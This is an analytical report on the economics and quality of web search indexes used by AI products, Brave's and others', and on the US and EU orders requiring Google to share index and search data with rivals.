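Users who join Brave's Web Discovery Project help it find pages by letting the browser send it anonymous data about their searches and the pages they visit. A crawler that follows links will never find a site that no other site links to, such as a village hall's website advertised only on a poster. If someone in the project types in the address, Brave can learn that the page exists and that at least one person wanted it. When Brave opened its search API, it said that the project added millions of new pages to the index every day and helped keep out spam and dead links.

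The project gives Brave a small version of the data that Google gets from its own users, but it covers only people who chose Brave's browser and agreed to take part. They probably visit more technology sites than most people do, and perhaps none of them lives near the village hall.

Even with this help, Brave relied on Bing for about 7% of its results until August 2023, when it built its own index of images and videos, according to Wikipedia's *Brave Search*.

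Brave has said that its index holds over 30 billion pages and that it adds or refreshes more than 100 million pages a day. It more recently gave the size as 40 billion. At 100 million a day, a full pass through 40 billion pages would take 400 days. If Brave visited every page equally often, its copy of a page that changes monthly would be current only about 7.5% of the time. Brave surely visits important pages more often, and data from its browser should help it choose them. The cost of crawling is unlikely to limit Brave, because 100 million downloads a day would cost only about $600,000 a year at the prices assumed earlier.

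Many of Brave's customers are AI companies. MediaPost reported that Jean-Paul Schmetz, who runs Brave's search advertising, named Snowflake, Cohere and Mistral as major buyers. The publishers now suing Brave also name Perplexity and Anthropic as customers. Brave claims to supply most of the ten leading language models, according to Sacra's *Brave's Growing Copyright Exposure*.

Brave offers these customers text that a language model can use directly, not just a list of links. Its service runs an ordinary search on the index, then breaks the best pages into passages and ranks those passages.

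Large customers probably pay much less than half a cent per query. Brave reports billions of API calls a week. Two billion a week at half a cent each would bring in $520 million a year, about five times the revenue that press reports attribute to the whole company. If those reports are roughly right, the average call brings in less than a tenth of a cent. At that price, paying for an index takes an enormous number of searches.

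Brave comes closest to being an independent supplier that an AI company can pay. But its index is about a tenth the size that Google's was in 2020, and the publishers' lawsuits could shrink it or shorten the extracts that Brave sells.

### Comparing the page counts

The published sizes look comparable but count different things:

| Index | Size | What it counts | Time to refresh everything |
|---|---|---|---|
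| Google, 2020 | about 400 billion, unconfirmed | documents in the index | not published |
| Perplexity | over 200 billion | addresses | about 116 days at 20,000 pages a second |
| Brave | 40 billion | pages | about 400 days at 100 million pages a day |
| Common Crawl, October 2026 | 2.16 billion | pages copied in one crawl | each crawl is a new sample |

Addresses are the easiest thing to collect, because many of them can lead to the same page. Google discards about nine in ten of its links as duplicates. If Perplexity's 200 billion addresses include duplicates at the same rate, they lead to about 20 billion different pages, half as many as Brave has. But Perplexity may well have removed duplicates before counting, in which case its index could be several times the size of Brave's.

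A page count also gives no idea of how much of an index is spam or how old the copies are.

### Exa, Apple and the European projects

Exa relies heavily on embeddings. The interviewer in Sacra's *Will Bryk, CEO of Exa, on building search for AI agents* sees Exa as mainly a supplier to AI developers, and its own website as more of a demonstration. The interviewer also assumes that Exa doesn't compute embeddings for every page, and asks Bryk whether it judges quality partly by how often people share a page. Choosing pages that way would save money and keep out junk, and it should work well for research and technical questions. But it would also leave out useful pages that nobody shares, such as one listing a village hall's opening hours.

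Apple has an index too, although it doesn't run a public search engine. The U.S. Department of Justice says the index covers billions of websites but redacts the exact number. Apple executive Eddy Cue testified in 2025 that the company was still indexing the web. Apple is better placed than any start-up to challenge Google because it has money, an index and control of the default search engine on every iPhone. But Google's payments also give Apple the strongest reason not to, and Cue said he couldn't disagree that they had discouraged it from building a search engine.

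The Berlin search engine Ecosia and its French counterpart Qwant formed a joint company in 2024 to build an index, after years of relying largely on Bing. They already have users, so they can replace Bing's results gradually, starting with the queries their own index handles well. The Open Web Index, an EU-funded research project that began in 2022, aims to provide a shared index on which other organisations can build their own search engines without each paying to crawl the same pages. Mojeek, a small British search engine, has run its own crawler since the 2000s. It has stayed independent on a small budget, though its index is much smaller than Google's.

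### Why Cliqz and Neeva closed

Gabriel Weinberg, who runs DuckDuckGo, testified that about half a dozen companies had tried to match Google's scale and gone out of business because it cost too much. But Cliqz and Neeva both built working search technology before they closed, so the cost of an index can't be the only reason they failed.

Cliqz seems to have lacked users more than a workable index. It could not keep its technology going, but Brave has since improved that technology a great deal, and it now supports an index of 40 billion pages. Brave had users to search with it from the start. In October 2021, four months after launching Brave Search, Brave made it the default in its browser in the United States, Canada, Britain, France and Germany. The browser had nearly 60 million users by the time Brave opened its search API.

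Neeva began in 2019 and still relied partly on Bing in 2022, but outsiders could not easily tell how much. An expert witness knew that Neeva used some of Bing's results but had no basis for estimating how many, according to a transcript from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2023).

Neeva's main problem was a lack of regular users. Its incomplete index doesn't seem to have caused its closure, because Bing filled the gaps. More money would have kept Neeva open longer, but it would still have needed a way to reach people who use their phone or browser's default search engine.

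Weinberg testified that building a large index takes years, tuning it takes more years, and gaining enough users takes longer still. He thought a rival would be unlikely to match Google's scale even after ten to fifteen years.

OpenAI is working in the opposite order from Neeva, building its index after attracting users. ChatGPT had more than 100 million daily users by the end of 2024, when OpenAI's index was still far from the 80% target. OpenAI doesn't have to persuade people to try an unfamiliar search engine, and it can learn from users' questions which pages its index lacks. Until it has indexed those pages, though, it has to get them from Microsoft or from companies that scrape Google.

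## How AI search compares with Google in quality and use

An AI search product can answer badly because its index lacks the right page, or because its language model picks the wrong page or misreads the right one. Most tests score only the final answer, so they don't separate the quality of the index from the quality of the model.

### Separating the model from the index

A simple formula shows how the two combine:

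share of right answers = r × u + (1 − r) × m

Here r is the share of questions for which the search finds the evidence, u is how often the model answers correctly with that evidence, and m is how often it answers correctly without it. Suppose one product finds the evidence for 90% of questions and answers 60% of those correctly, while another finds it for 60% and answers 90% of those correctly. If both answer 10% of the remaining questions correctly, the first scores 55% and the second scores 58%, even though the second has a much worse index.

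Researchers can isolate the effect of the search provider by running the same model with several providers. In *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on the same 100 hard questions using search results from Brave, Tavily and Firecrawl, and kept everything else the same. Another language model checked whether the text each search returned was enough to answer the question.

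| Supplier | Right answers | Questions with evidence after one search | Questions with evidence by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brave | 25 | 24 | 33 |
| Tavily | 25 | 12 | 24 |
| Firecrawl | 26 | 9 | 19 |

Brave found evidence far more often than Firecrawl, partly because it returned about three times as much text, but this did not lead to more correct answers. GPT-5.4 got at least eight questions wrong even though Brave had returned the evidence, and it got at least seven right when the checking model recognised no evidence in Firecrawl's results, presumably by using memory or inference. The test had only 100 questions, so it could also have missed a real difference in accuracy of up to about ten points.

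The model answered 44 of the questions correctly in at least one of its three runs, which suggests that the suppliers find different things. Some of the gain over a single run is probably chance, because the model ran only once with each supplier.

None of the three suppliers is Google, but *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025), a technical report on an AI agent, gives a more direct comparison. On GAIA, a set of questions that often take several steps to answer, the agent scored 75.2% with Google's results and 58.8% with Bing's. Google's lead was 24 points on the easiest questions and 8 on the hardest. The agent's developers suggest that Google may have done better because they reached it through SerpApi, which let the agent filter results by date, location and category. That advantage would not depend on the size of Google's index. Even so, the 16-point gap is large and fits OpenAI's complaints about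 the quality of its search supplier.

Changing the model can matter more than changing the search engine. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) tested 13 language models and two search APIs that write their own answers on questions about recent news. Accuracy ranged from 11% to 90%, and some models did badly because they could not follow the instructions for using the search tool. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) gives every model the same search tool, which runs on Brave's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first even without Google's index, and it needed fewer searches than the other top models.

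### Recent events and pages that are hard to find

*Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp et al., 2025) compared Google's ordinary results with five AI search systems on 4,706 queries. On 100 queries trending on September 15, 2025, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that always searches covered 72% of the relevant topics, Google's ordinary results covered 67%, and Gemini covered 66%.

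A version of GPT-4o that decides whether to search covered only 51% of the topics. When asked how the boxer Ricky Hatton had died, it said he was alive. Both versions came from OpenAI, so a good index doesn't keep a chatbot up to date if the model doesn't use it. The comparison is slightly unfair to Google, because the researchers counted only the titles and short extracts on its first page of results, not the linked pages. It also measures which topics a response covers, not whether its statements are true.

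AI products also tend to cite newer pages. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Shift*, collected sources for 100 queries about consumer electronics and 100 about cars. The median ages of the pages, in days, were:

| System | Electronics | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 62 | 148 |
| GPT-4o | 80 | 162 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 90 | 217 |
| Google | 130 | 493 |

This doesn't mean Google's index is out of date, because Google may have the newer pages but rank an established review above them. An old review can still be the best one. The researchers also could not date more than half of the pages about cars that Google returned.

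Hard-to-find pages are a better test of an index, and AI products do poorly on them. *Needle in the Web* (2025) asks a system to find one particular web page. Perplexity Sonar succeeded 33% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 30%, and both fell to about 13% on the hardest questions. Gemini had access to Google's search through its official search tool but still did not beat Sonar. Both models are now old, and newer ones would probably write better queries.

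AI search may also be weak on local news. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) found that language models use less local and less diverse news than search engines do.

On simple factual questions, systems differ mainly in how often they give a definite answer. *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (2026) compared nine systems on Chinese questions. When they gave a definite answer, all nine were right 73–79% of the time. But search engines gave one for more than 83% of queries, while Qwen-Max, a language model, gave one for fewer than 43%. When non-answers count as errors, search engines got 62–72% right and AI Overviews 56–61%.

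AI answers can also change within minutes. Kirsten and colleagues asked each system the same yes-or-no questions twice, five minutes apart. With randomness set as low as each system allowed, between 9% and 27% of the answers changed. Google's AI Overview first answered that the Spanish province of Soria does not border Navarre, then that it does. Ordinary search results also disagree with each other, but the user can see the disagreement. Google's top ten results all supported the same answer for only 16% of the questions.

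### What overlapping sources can show

Several studies measure how much the sources used by AI products and Google overlap. They usually divide the number of sources two systems share by the total number of distinct sources they use. If each system cites ten websites and they share three, the overlap is 3 ÷ 17, or about 18%.

Chen and colleagues compared the websites cited by four AI products with those in Google's top ten, using 1,000 requests for rankings such as "Top 10 most reliable smartphones". The average overlap was 15.2% for Perplexity, 12.6% for Claude, 11.1% for Gemini and 4.0% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o cited none of the websites in Google's top ten for more than half of the requests.

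The low overlap doesn't necessarily mean that the chatbots search a different index, because Gemini used Google Search in this test and still overlapped less with Google's top ten than Claude or Perplexity did. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found an average overlap of only 18% between AI Overviews and Google's ordinary results, though Google produces both. Chance explains little of the difference, because two runs of the same system differed much less.

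Low overlap between an AI product's sources and Google's top results is weak evidence about whose index the product uses, because the product may reword the question, run several searches and pick out passages from pages that rank too low for most people to see. Kirsten and colleagues found that 53% of the websites in AI Overviews were missing from Google's top ten results, and 27% were missing from the top 100. A larger audit of 55,393 queries by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, summarised in *User First Intelligence* (2026), found that nearly 30% were missing from the first page. The two samples contained different queries, which may explain the gap.

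AI search engines can give similar answers even when they cite different websites. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) used embeddings to compare the meaning of AI answers to 331 questions, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. Google and Baidu cited few of the same websites, but their answers in Chinese had a median similarity of 0.81, slightly higher than the 0.79 between Google's own answers in Chinese and English. The measure is rough, because two answers that differ only in a date can score close to 1.

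A rival index can support answers to common questions without the pages Google ranks highest. Hundreds of pages explain how to choose a smartphone, for example, so others can take their place. Chen and colleagues found that most AI products' overlap with Google was 3 to 4 points higher for less familiar brands, apparently because fewer pages cover those brands, which makes a missing page harder to replace.

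The choice of source matters even when the answers sound alike. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found that AI Overviews on medical questions cited only 44.4% of Google's top five ordinary results. The Overviews relied more on commercial health publishers, while the ordinary results included more university hospitals and government health services. Google therefore often used other sources in its Overviews even though it had better ones in its index.

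### How many people use AI search

Google still had 90% of the search market in June 2026, according to *Google dominance is cracking in the AI era* (Stan, 2026). The number of Google queries reached a record in the first quarter, and its search advertising revenue was 19.1% higher than a year earlier.

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion active users by November 2026, up from 1 billion two months earlier. Schwartz (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* that Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, said its "search-like queries" had reached about a fifth of Google's volume. Southern (2026) reported in *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says* that OpenAI counts each question that sends ChatGPT to the web. That count excludes requests to define a word or explain a simple task.

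Fry did not give a source for Google's volume. PPC Land reports about 13.7 billion Google searches a day, based on January 2025 data. A fifth of that is 2.7 billion, more than the 2.5 billion prompts of all kinds that ChatGPT received each day in July 2025. ChatGPT has many more users now and may search more often, so the claim could be true. But OpenAI may go public early next year, so it has a reason to choose a flattering comparison.

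The figure also depends on what counts as a search. An analysis by OpenAI and Harvard classed 24% of ChatGPT conversations as purely seeking information. That share of the July 2025 prompts is 600 million a day, or about 4% of Google's volume. The marketing company Ahrefs used a broader definition and got 12%.

Google's 90% share appears to leave chatbots out. Suppose Google handles 90 of every 100 searches on search engines, and ChatGPT handles a further 18, a fifth of Google's number. Google's share of the total is then

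90 ÷ 118 ≈ 76%

which is still a very strong position, but not the one that the usual figure suggests.

If OpenAI's claim is even roughly right, ChatGPT has enough searches to justify its own index. By the earlier estimates, a Google-sized index becomes cheaper than buying search results at about 720 million searches a day, and even a third of 2.7 billion would be more than that.

Google's Gemini chatbot has gained on ChatGPT. ChatGPT's share of the app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2%, according to data from the research company Apptopia reported by Fortune (2026). Google's AI Overviews reach even more people because they appear on its ordinary results page. They had over 2 billion monthly users by mid-2025, according to Communications of the ACM. Google also offers AI Mode, which gives longer answers.

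### Which of the court's findings still hold

In *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025), the US District Court for the District of Columbia described chatbots as useful to tens of millions of people but "not yet close to replacing" general search engines. That figure is now far out of date. Chatbots are still not close to replacing Google as a whole, since its queries and revenue have continued to grow, but a service with perhaps a fifth of Google's volume is a serious competitor.

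The court's figures for the chatbot market are also out of date. OpenAI put its share of the US market at about 85% in December 2024, with Gemini at 7%. Apptopia measures only app use, so its numbers aren't directly comparable, but they leave little doubt that Google has caught up considerably.

The court also found that navigational queries, in which someone searches for a website they already have in mind, such as Facebook, make up nearly 12% of Google's queries and include its five most common ones. Perplexity told the court that they were not a core use of its product. This has probably changed less than the other findings, because someone who only wants to open a website gains nothing from a written answer. Any index can handle these queries easily, so Google keeps them more because it is convenient than because its results are better.

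The court also found that people did not yet commonly use chatbots for shopping, and that chatbots had not taken commercial queries from Google. These findings are now partly out of date. ChatGPT shows adverts, and in October 2026 OpenAI announced that its adverts would include pictures of sponsored products, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称ChatGPT搜索量已达谷歌20%* (2026). But growth in Google's advertising revenue suggests that Google had not lost many valuable shopping queries by early 2026.

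The court found that AI Overviews had raised the number of Google searches in the United States by 1.5% to 2%. The record number of queries in 2026 is consistent with this, though it doesn't show how much AI Overviews contributed. Google has at least added AI answers to its results page without driving people away from search.

### Defaults, habit and advertising

A better index doesn't automatically bring in users. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed more than 24,000 conversations on a website where people compare AI search products, and found that the quality of the news sources in an answer had no significant effect on which answer people preferred. In Allcott and colleagues' field experiment, people likewise responded only weakly to worse results on Bing.

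Defaults have a stronger effect because most people search from their browser's address bar or their phone's home screen. The court's judgment bans exclusive deals for Google Search, Chrome and the Gemini app, and Google can no longer make its payments depend on keeping a default position for more than a year. A phone maker can accept Google's money for search and still install a rival's chatbot. But Google can still pay for defaults, because the judge feared that banning these payments would seriously harm the browser companies and phone makers that depend on them.

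A rival can now bid for these positions every year, but it has to bid against Google and its advertising income. Smaller companies tend to get less prominent places. Perplexity's deal with Motorola, for example, put its app on new phones but not on the home screen. ChatGPT avoided this problem because people installed its app or visited its website for help with writing and other tasks, then began to search there too. By contrast, Bing had only about 3% of the market in 2023, despite having its own index.

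OpenAI would need little advertising to pay for an index. At 2.7 billion searches a day, a Google-sized index would cost about a quarter of a cent per search by the earlier estimates. Fry said adverts had not reduced people's use of ChatGPT. It is less clear whether advertising can also cover the cost of running the model, which writes an answer to every question, including the many that attract no adverts.

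OpenAI also has far fewer visitors to offer the websites it crawls. Ahrefs studied 76,000 websites and found that Google sent them 190 times as many visitors as ChatGPT did.

Google can copy chatbots' main advantage, their written answers, more easily than AI companies can build an index like Google's. Witnesses told the court that no AI company's model stayed far ahead of the others for long. Google trains its own models, already has the index, and can put a written answer at the top of a page that billions of people visit, next to the adverts it already sells. Users see these answers, called AI Overviews, without installing anything or changing a default setting. AI Overviews appeared in about 6% of Google searches in January 2025 and nearly 20% by May, according to the marketing company Semrush.

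Google has a search advertising business to protect. When the court heard evidence in 2025, the Gemini app had no adverts, and Google wanted to send Gemini users with shopping questions to its search engine, where it could earn money from them. Google could lose income if an AI answer settles a shopping question without a click on an advert, whereas a newcomer has no such income to lose.

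## Orders to open Google's index and search data to rivals

Google's rivals lack its list of obscure pages and its records of what people click, and Google has never sold them either in full. In December 2025, a US court ordered Google to share part of this data, and in July 2026 the European Commission issued its own order. Google is fighting both orders. Sharing in Europe is due to start in January 2027. In the US case, the two sides were still arguing over details in October 2026.

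### The US case

The US Department of Justice and a group of states sued Google in October 2020. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had used exclusive distribution contracts to maintain illegal monopolies in general search and in the text adverts beside search results. After a second trial, he set out the remedies in a September 2025 opinion and entered the final judgment on December 5.

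The judge ordered Google to share data, search results and adverts with competitors, but refused to make it sell its Chrome browser, offer users a choice of search engines, or stop paying for default positions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained that the remedies cover AI companies so that Google can't carry its dominance in search over into AI. A chatbot is covered if one of its main functions is answering questions on a wide variety of topics using public information. This includes ChatGPT but not a bank's customer service bot.

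To receive anything, a company must become a Qualified Competitor. It must meet data-security standards, accept regular audits and pose no risk to US national security. It must also show that it plans to invest and compete in search or search advertising, and it must reapply every year. Google asked for the yearly check because a company might drop its plans and put its own name on Google's results. The government called this red tape, but the judge agreed with Google. He expected companies such as Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to have no difficulty.

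The judgment took effect in February 2026 and lasts six years, unless the court extends it or it ends early.

### A list of addresses without the pages

The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) requires Google to hand over a list of every page in its web index within 30 days of a company's certification. For each page, the list gives:

- an identifier, and a note of which other pages Google considers duplicates of it
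- the page's address
- when Google first saw the address and when it last crawled it
- a spam score
- a flag for the type of device

The list doesn't include the text of the pages or Google's scores for their quality and popularity. It also leaves out Google's separate indexes of images, videos and other material that doesn't come from crawling the web.

Suppose the index still has about 400 billion pages and each entry takes 150 bytes. The list would then fill 60 terabytes, which fits on two large storage machines. The pages themselves, at 100 kilobytes each, would fill 40 petabytes, and a rival would have to download them all. At the 39,000 pages a second estimated earlier for a large crawler, that takes about four months. At the earlier prices it costs

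400 billion pages × 2 seconds × 3 cents an hour ≈ $6.7 million

which is surprisingly cheap. The rival wouldn't have to search through trillions of links for these addresses, and it could skip the duplicates and the worst spam. It would also learn about pages it might never have found. A village hall's page with a single link from a parish website is on the list if Google has indexed it.

The list doesn't show which pages matter. A company that can afford an index of 30 billion pages would have to choose about one in 13 of the listed pages. It could download everything once, use the links on the pages to compute something like PageRank, and keep the highest-ranked pages.

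The crawl times are a weaker clue to how often a rival should recrawl a site. If Google revisits a site's pages every 30 days, the time since the last visit ranges from 0 to 30 days and averages 15. One page's crawl time shows little, but the average over a thousand pages on the same site gives a good idea of Google's schedule. The rival could copy that schedule without having watched the site for years.

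The list will go out of date, and the judgment mentions no updates to it. In the German academic archive, 62% of the changing pages survived each half-year. At that rate, only about 38% of the list's addresses would still work after a year. Other parts of the web may change faster or slower. A crawler can find many new pages by revisiting sites it already has, but it would still miss new sites that hardly anyone links to.

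The list also doesn't give the rival permission to crawl websites or copy their content. Websites can still block the rival's crawler, and under the judgment, sharing the index data isn't meant to transfer anyone else's intellectual property. A publisher could sue the rival over copied articles, as News Corp has sued Brave.

### The user data behind Glue and RankEmbed

Google must also share the user data behind Glue, its log of queries and clicks, and RankEmbed, its model for matching queries with pages by meaning. It does not have to share its algorithms, ranking signals or the models themselves. Qualified Competitors pay only the marginal cost, meaning Google's cost of supplying one more copy.

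This data would make the list of addresses much more useful, because a rival could use the clicks in the Glue log to decide which of the 400 billion pages to keep. Even a page that users clicked only twice is probably a better choice than one Google has never shown anyone.

The data covers only users in the United States, and only what Google collects automatically from their devices. That seems to exclude the paid raters' scores that RankEmbed also trains on, though a rival could replace those scores fairly cheaply with labels from a language model.

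Google has to release the data at least twice. The court will decide whether to order more releases, based partly on how useful the data still is after privacy protections. A ranking model could learn a lot from two releases about how people search, but they would not help with the latest news.

A licence will forbid recipients from selling the data or passing it on without permission. Recipients may use the data only to serve people through a search engine, search adverts or an AI product. It is unclear how this applies to Exa and other suppliers that sell mainly to software developers.

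### Renting Google's results for five years

A Qualified Competitor can also license Google's live search results for five years. It gets the ranked web links, spelling corrections and other changes to queries, and some of the maps, images, videos and fact boxes that Google already supplies to other customers. Google must offer terms at least as good as those in its existing contracts. The rival pays a commercial price for this license rather than the marginal cost.

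In the first year, the rival can use Google for up to 40% of its US queries, and it chooses which ones. The limit then falls over five years at a pace the court has yet to set. If it fell by eight percentage points a year, a company whose own index answers 80% of its queries could send Google the other 20% for the first three years, when the limits would be 40%, 32% and 24%. It would have to answer 84% itself in the fourth year and 92% in the fifth.

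This suits a search engine that has solved the easy part of the 80–20 problem better than it suits OpenAI. According to Nick Turley, a little over half of what people want from ChatGPT depends on long-tail queries, and even the first year's limit would not cover all of them.

The licence protects rivals better than Microsoft's Bing terms. Google may keep or use a rival's queries only as far as its most restrictive existing contract allows, so it would learn less from the rare searches it answers for the rival. But Google can apply its usual restrictions on scraping and indexing the results, which probably prevents a rival from storing them to build its own index.

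Qualified Competitors can also license Google's search adverts for five years. The adverts could help a new search engine as much as the results do, because it would otherwise start with no advertisers.

### Queries that a chatbot writes

Google has to supply results only for queries that come from a rival's human users in the United States. The judgment excludes "synthetic queries" but does not define them. The exclusion hardly affects DuckDuckGo, because its users type their own searches. ChatGPT and Claude write search queries themselves, so the value of the licence to them depends on what "synthetic queries" means.

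It could mean queries that don't stem from a person's question, such as millions of searches that a company generates to copy Google's rankings. ChatGPT's query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" would then be eligible, because a researcher had asked about cancer drugs. This reading fits the rest of the judgment, because the judge deliberately included AI products and it would be odd to give them a licence they could hardly use.

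But the phrase could also cover every query that software writes. The wording gives this reading some support, since it distinguishes synthetic queries from those of "human end users". Under this reading, a chatbot could send Google only the user's exact words. That would work for "claude shannon birth date" but not for a follow-up such as "and where did he study?", because "he" is unclear without the rest of the conversation.

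A compromise might require Google to answer one query per user request, which would cover about a third of ChatGPT's queries, since ChatGPT averages 3.1 per request. Any of these rules would be difficult to apply to an agent that checks flight prices every night without a new request from its user.

The court also has to decide how to count queries towards the 40% limit. Suppose users make 100 requests and the chatbot runs 310 searches to answer them:

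| What counts as a query | Searches allowed under the 40% limit | Requests fully covered |
|---|---|---|
| Each search | 124 | 40 |
| Each user request | 40 | about 13 |

If the denominator counts requests but Google counts every search against the limit, the licence loses about two thirds of its value.

### Where the US case stands

The judgment leaves many details to the government and to a Technical Committee of five experts. The Justice Department, a second group of states and Google choose one member each, and a majority of those three picks the other two. The committee can inspect Google's source code, and it helps the government decide how to protect users' privacy. Once the government has settled the privacy rules, Google has up to six months to put them in place. If the rules were settled at the end of 2026, rivals might not receive the first user data until the middle of 2027.

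Google asked to suspend the sharing during its appeal, but the request failed in May 2026 because sharing was still months away. In October, Google told the court that the government's proposed measures were unreasonable and went beyond the judge's order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

Both sides have appealed. Google wants the appeals court to overturn the monopoly finding, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The government wants to keep the finding and stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026).

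The two sides jointly asked for oral argument as early as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. If Google wins, the judgment and any product that relies on it lose their legal basis. That risk makes the five-year licence less attractive to investors.

### The European order

The European Union's order is based on the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a law that places extra duties on very large platforms. Since March 2024, the act has required Google to share data on rankings, queries, clicks and views with other search engines on fair terms, after anonymizing its users.

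Google's first attempt to share search data attracted almost no buyers. Rijo (2026), in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*, explains that Google released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months. It gave no location more precise than a country. It published each quarter's data three months after the quarter ended, so the average search was four and a half months old when rivals received it.

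This method removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. The files still had about 30 billion rows a quarter, but they left out most rare queries. A rival could learn a lot about searches for "weather", which it probably handled well already, but almost nothing about searches for a rare boiler fault. Google also refused to supply the data to AI chatbots.

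On July 16, 2026, the European Commission issued a binding decision specifying how Google must comply with the law. The decision carries no fine because it doesn't rule on whether Google broke the law (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026).

**Who qualifies.** Chatbots that search the web are eligible alongside ordinary search engines. A company must have had at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU over the past year. It must also have offered search there for two years, or be less than two years old and have raised more than €50 million. An independent auditor checks its safeguards before it receives any data, again within six months, and then every year. Sanctioned companies and some companies controlled by high-risk countries can't take part.

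Google has to give rivals the queries, their language and device type, the addresses of the results people saw, the position of each result and what users did with it. Locations can be as precise as a small statistical region, which typically has 150,000 to 800,000 people. Each company can receive data for up to five years, and Google shares it at least seven days after the searches. The delay makes the data useless for breaking news but matters little for topics that change slowly, such as boiler repairs.

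Rivals can use Google's data to understand queries, rank pages and decide what to index. They can't train general-purpose AI models on it, build advertising profiles or systematically copy Google's results. OpenAI could therefore use the data to improve ChatGPT's search system but not to train its next language model.

The two orders differ considerably:

| | US judgment | EU decision |
|---|---|---|
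| Page addresses | whole web index | results that users saw |
| Page text | no | no |
| User data | US users, at least two releases | European users, for up to five years |
| Live search results | yes, up to 40% of queries at first | no |
| Price | marginal cost for data, commercial terms for results | cost plus a limited return |

### How the European data stays anonymous

The Commission's method protects users in three steps. First, Google removes names, network addresses and exact times, and separates each person's searches. Someone who searches for a rare illness, a local school and a divorce lawyer might be easy to identify from all three searches together, but the searches reveal much less when they are unconnected entries among billions.

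Next, Google deletes unusually long queries and those with rare terms, such as full names, passwords and street addresses. Finally, it makes the remaining details vague enough that every user shares a location, device type and language with at least 1,000 people. For 95% of users, that group has at least 29,000 people.

The old rule required 30 people to type the same query. The new one requires 1,000 people to share the same background details, but not the same query, so a query can stay in the data even if only one person typed it. For example, if someone in Burgundy asks in French whether rabbits can eat cold pizza, that question can reach a rival. A Finnish speaker using a tablet in a small Portuguese region would probably belong to too small a group, so Google would have to give a broader location or delete the query.

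The rule on rare terms could still remove much of the data rivals want. A filter may treat "E119" as part of a password, and a village's name may be as rare as a person's. Rivals would benefit most from queries that combine ordinary words in unusual ways.

Google runs the filters, and it benefits from strict ones because they make the data less useful to competitors. DuckDuckGo has complained that it must pass outside audits of how it handles the data, while no outsider audits Google's figures on filtering and costs (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*). The Commission plans to review technical information about the filters, but it depends on Google to supply it.

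### The European price

Google may charge what it costs to prepare, store and send the data, plus a limited return on the capital this requires. Google had wanted to base the price on the data's value. Recipients split the shared costs equally. If preparing the system cost €20 million, each company would pay €2 million if ten applied at the start, or €10 million if only two did. OpenAI could easily afford either amount, but a small search engine might be unable to.

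Google can add a margin in exceptional cases, such as when the recipient is large enough to count as a gatekeeper, the DMA's term for the platforms it regulates most strictly. ChatGPT may be that large. Small and medium-sized companies never pay this margin.

Google has to set the final price by January 2027. On September 29, 2026, it challenged the order in an EU court in Luxembourg and asked the court to suspend the order while the case is pending, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026).

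### Privacy and rare searches

Google's main public objection to the European order is privacy. *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the order would expose people's private searches "without sufficient anonymization". Google also warned of "irreversible harm", according to *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (Euronews, 2026). The claim that the harm would be irreversible is strong, because nobody can take back leaked data.

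More recipients also mean more chances of a leak. Suppose each recipient has a 1% chance a year of losing the data. With ten recipients over five years, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39.5%

The 1% is only an assumption, and a leak would be less serious if the technical changes to the data had worked well. But the Commission also relies on contracts that require recipients to keep the data separate from their other records and not to identify anyone. Those contracts wouldn't bind someone who stole the data.

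The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, commented on the draft in May through its chair (Talus, 2026). It welcomed the effort but warned that the same measures might not be enough to make data anonymous in other circumstances, and asked the Commission to monitor closely how they work. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership's *A Single Standard for Anonymisation* (2026) argues that "anonymisation" should mean the same thing in the DMA as in the EU's general privacy law.

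Rare queries are the most useful to rivals and the most likely to identify someone, so no filter can fully preserve the data's usefulness and protect users' privacy. Google's original method was too strict to achieve the law's purpose. The Commission's version is far more useful to rivals but somewhat riskier for users. The US government and the Technical Committee face the same choice between usefulness and privacy.

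### Free riding and the incentive to invest

Google also objects that rivals would benefit from an index it spent billions of dollars developing. Even if the list of addresses prevented every wasted download, it would save a rival $80 million a year by the earlier cost estimates, or about 9% of the cost of a 400-billion-page index. The list's main value is that it includes pages a rival could not have found however much it spent.

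The user data is more of a gift, since no rival could collect it at a realistic cost. The judge justified sharing it on the grounds that antitrust remedies should deny a company what it gained by breaking the law, and Google gained some of its users through illegal contracts. But Google would have won many of them anyway by having a better search engine, and nobody can say exactly how much of the data it owes to the contracts.

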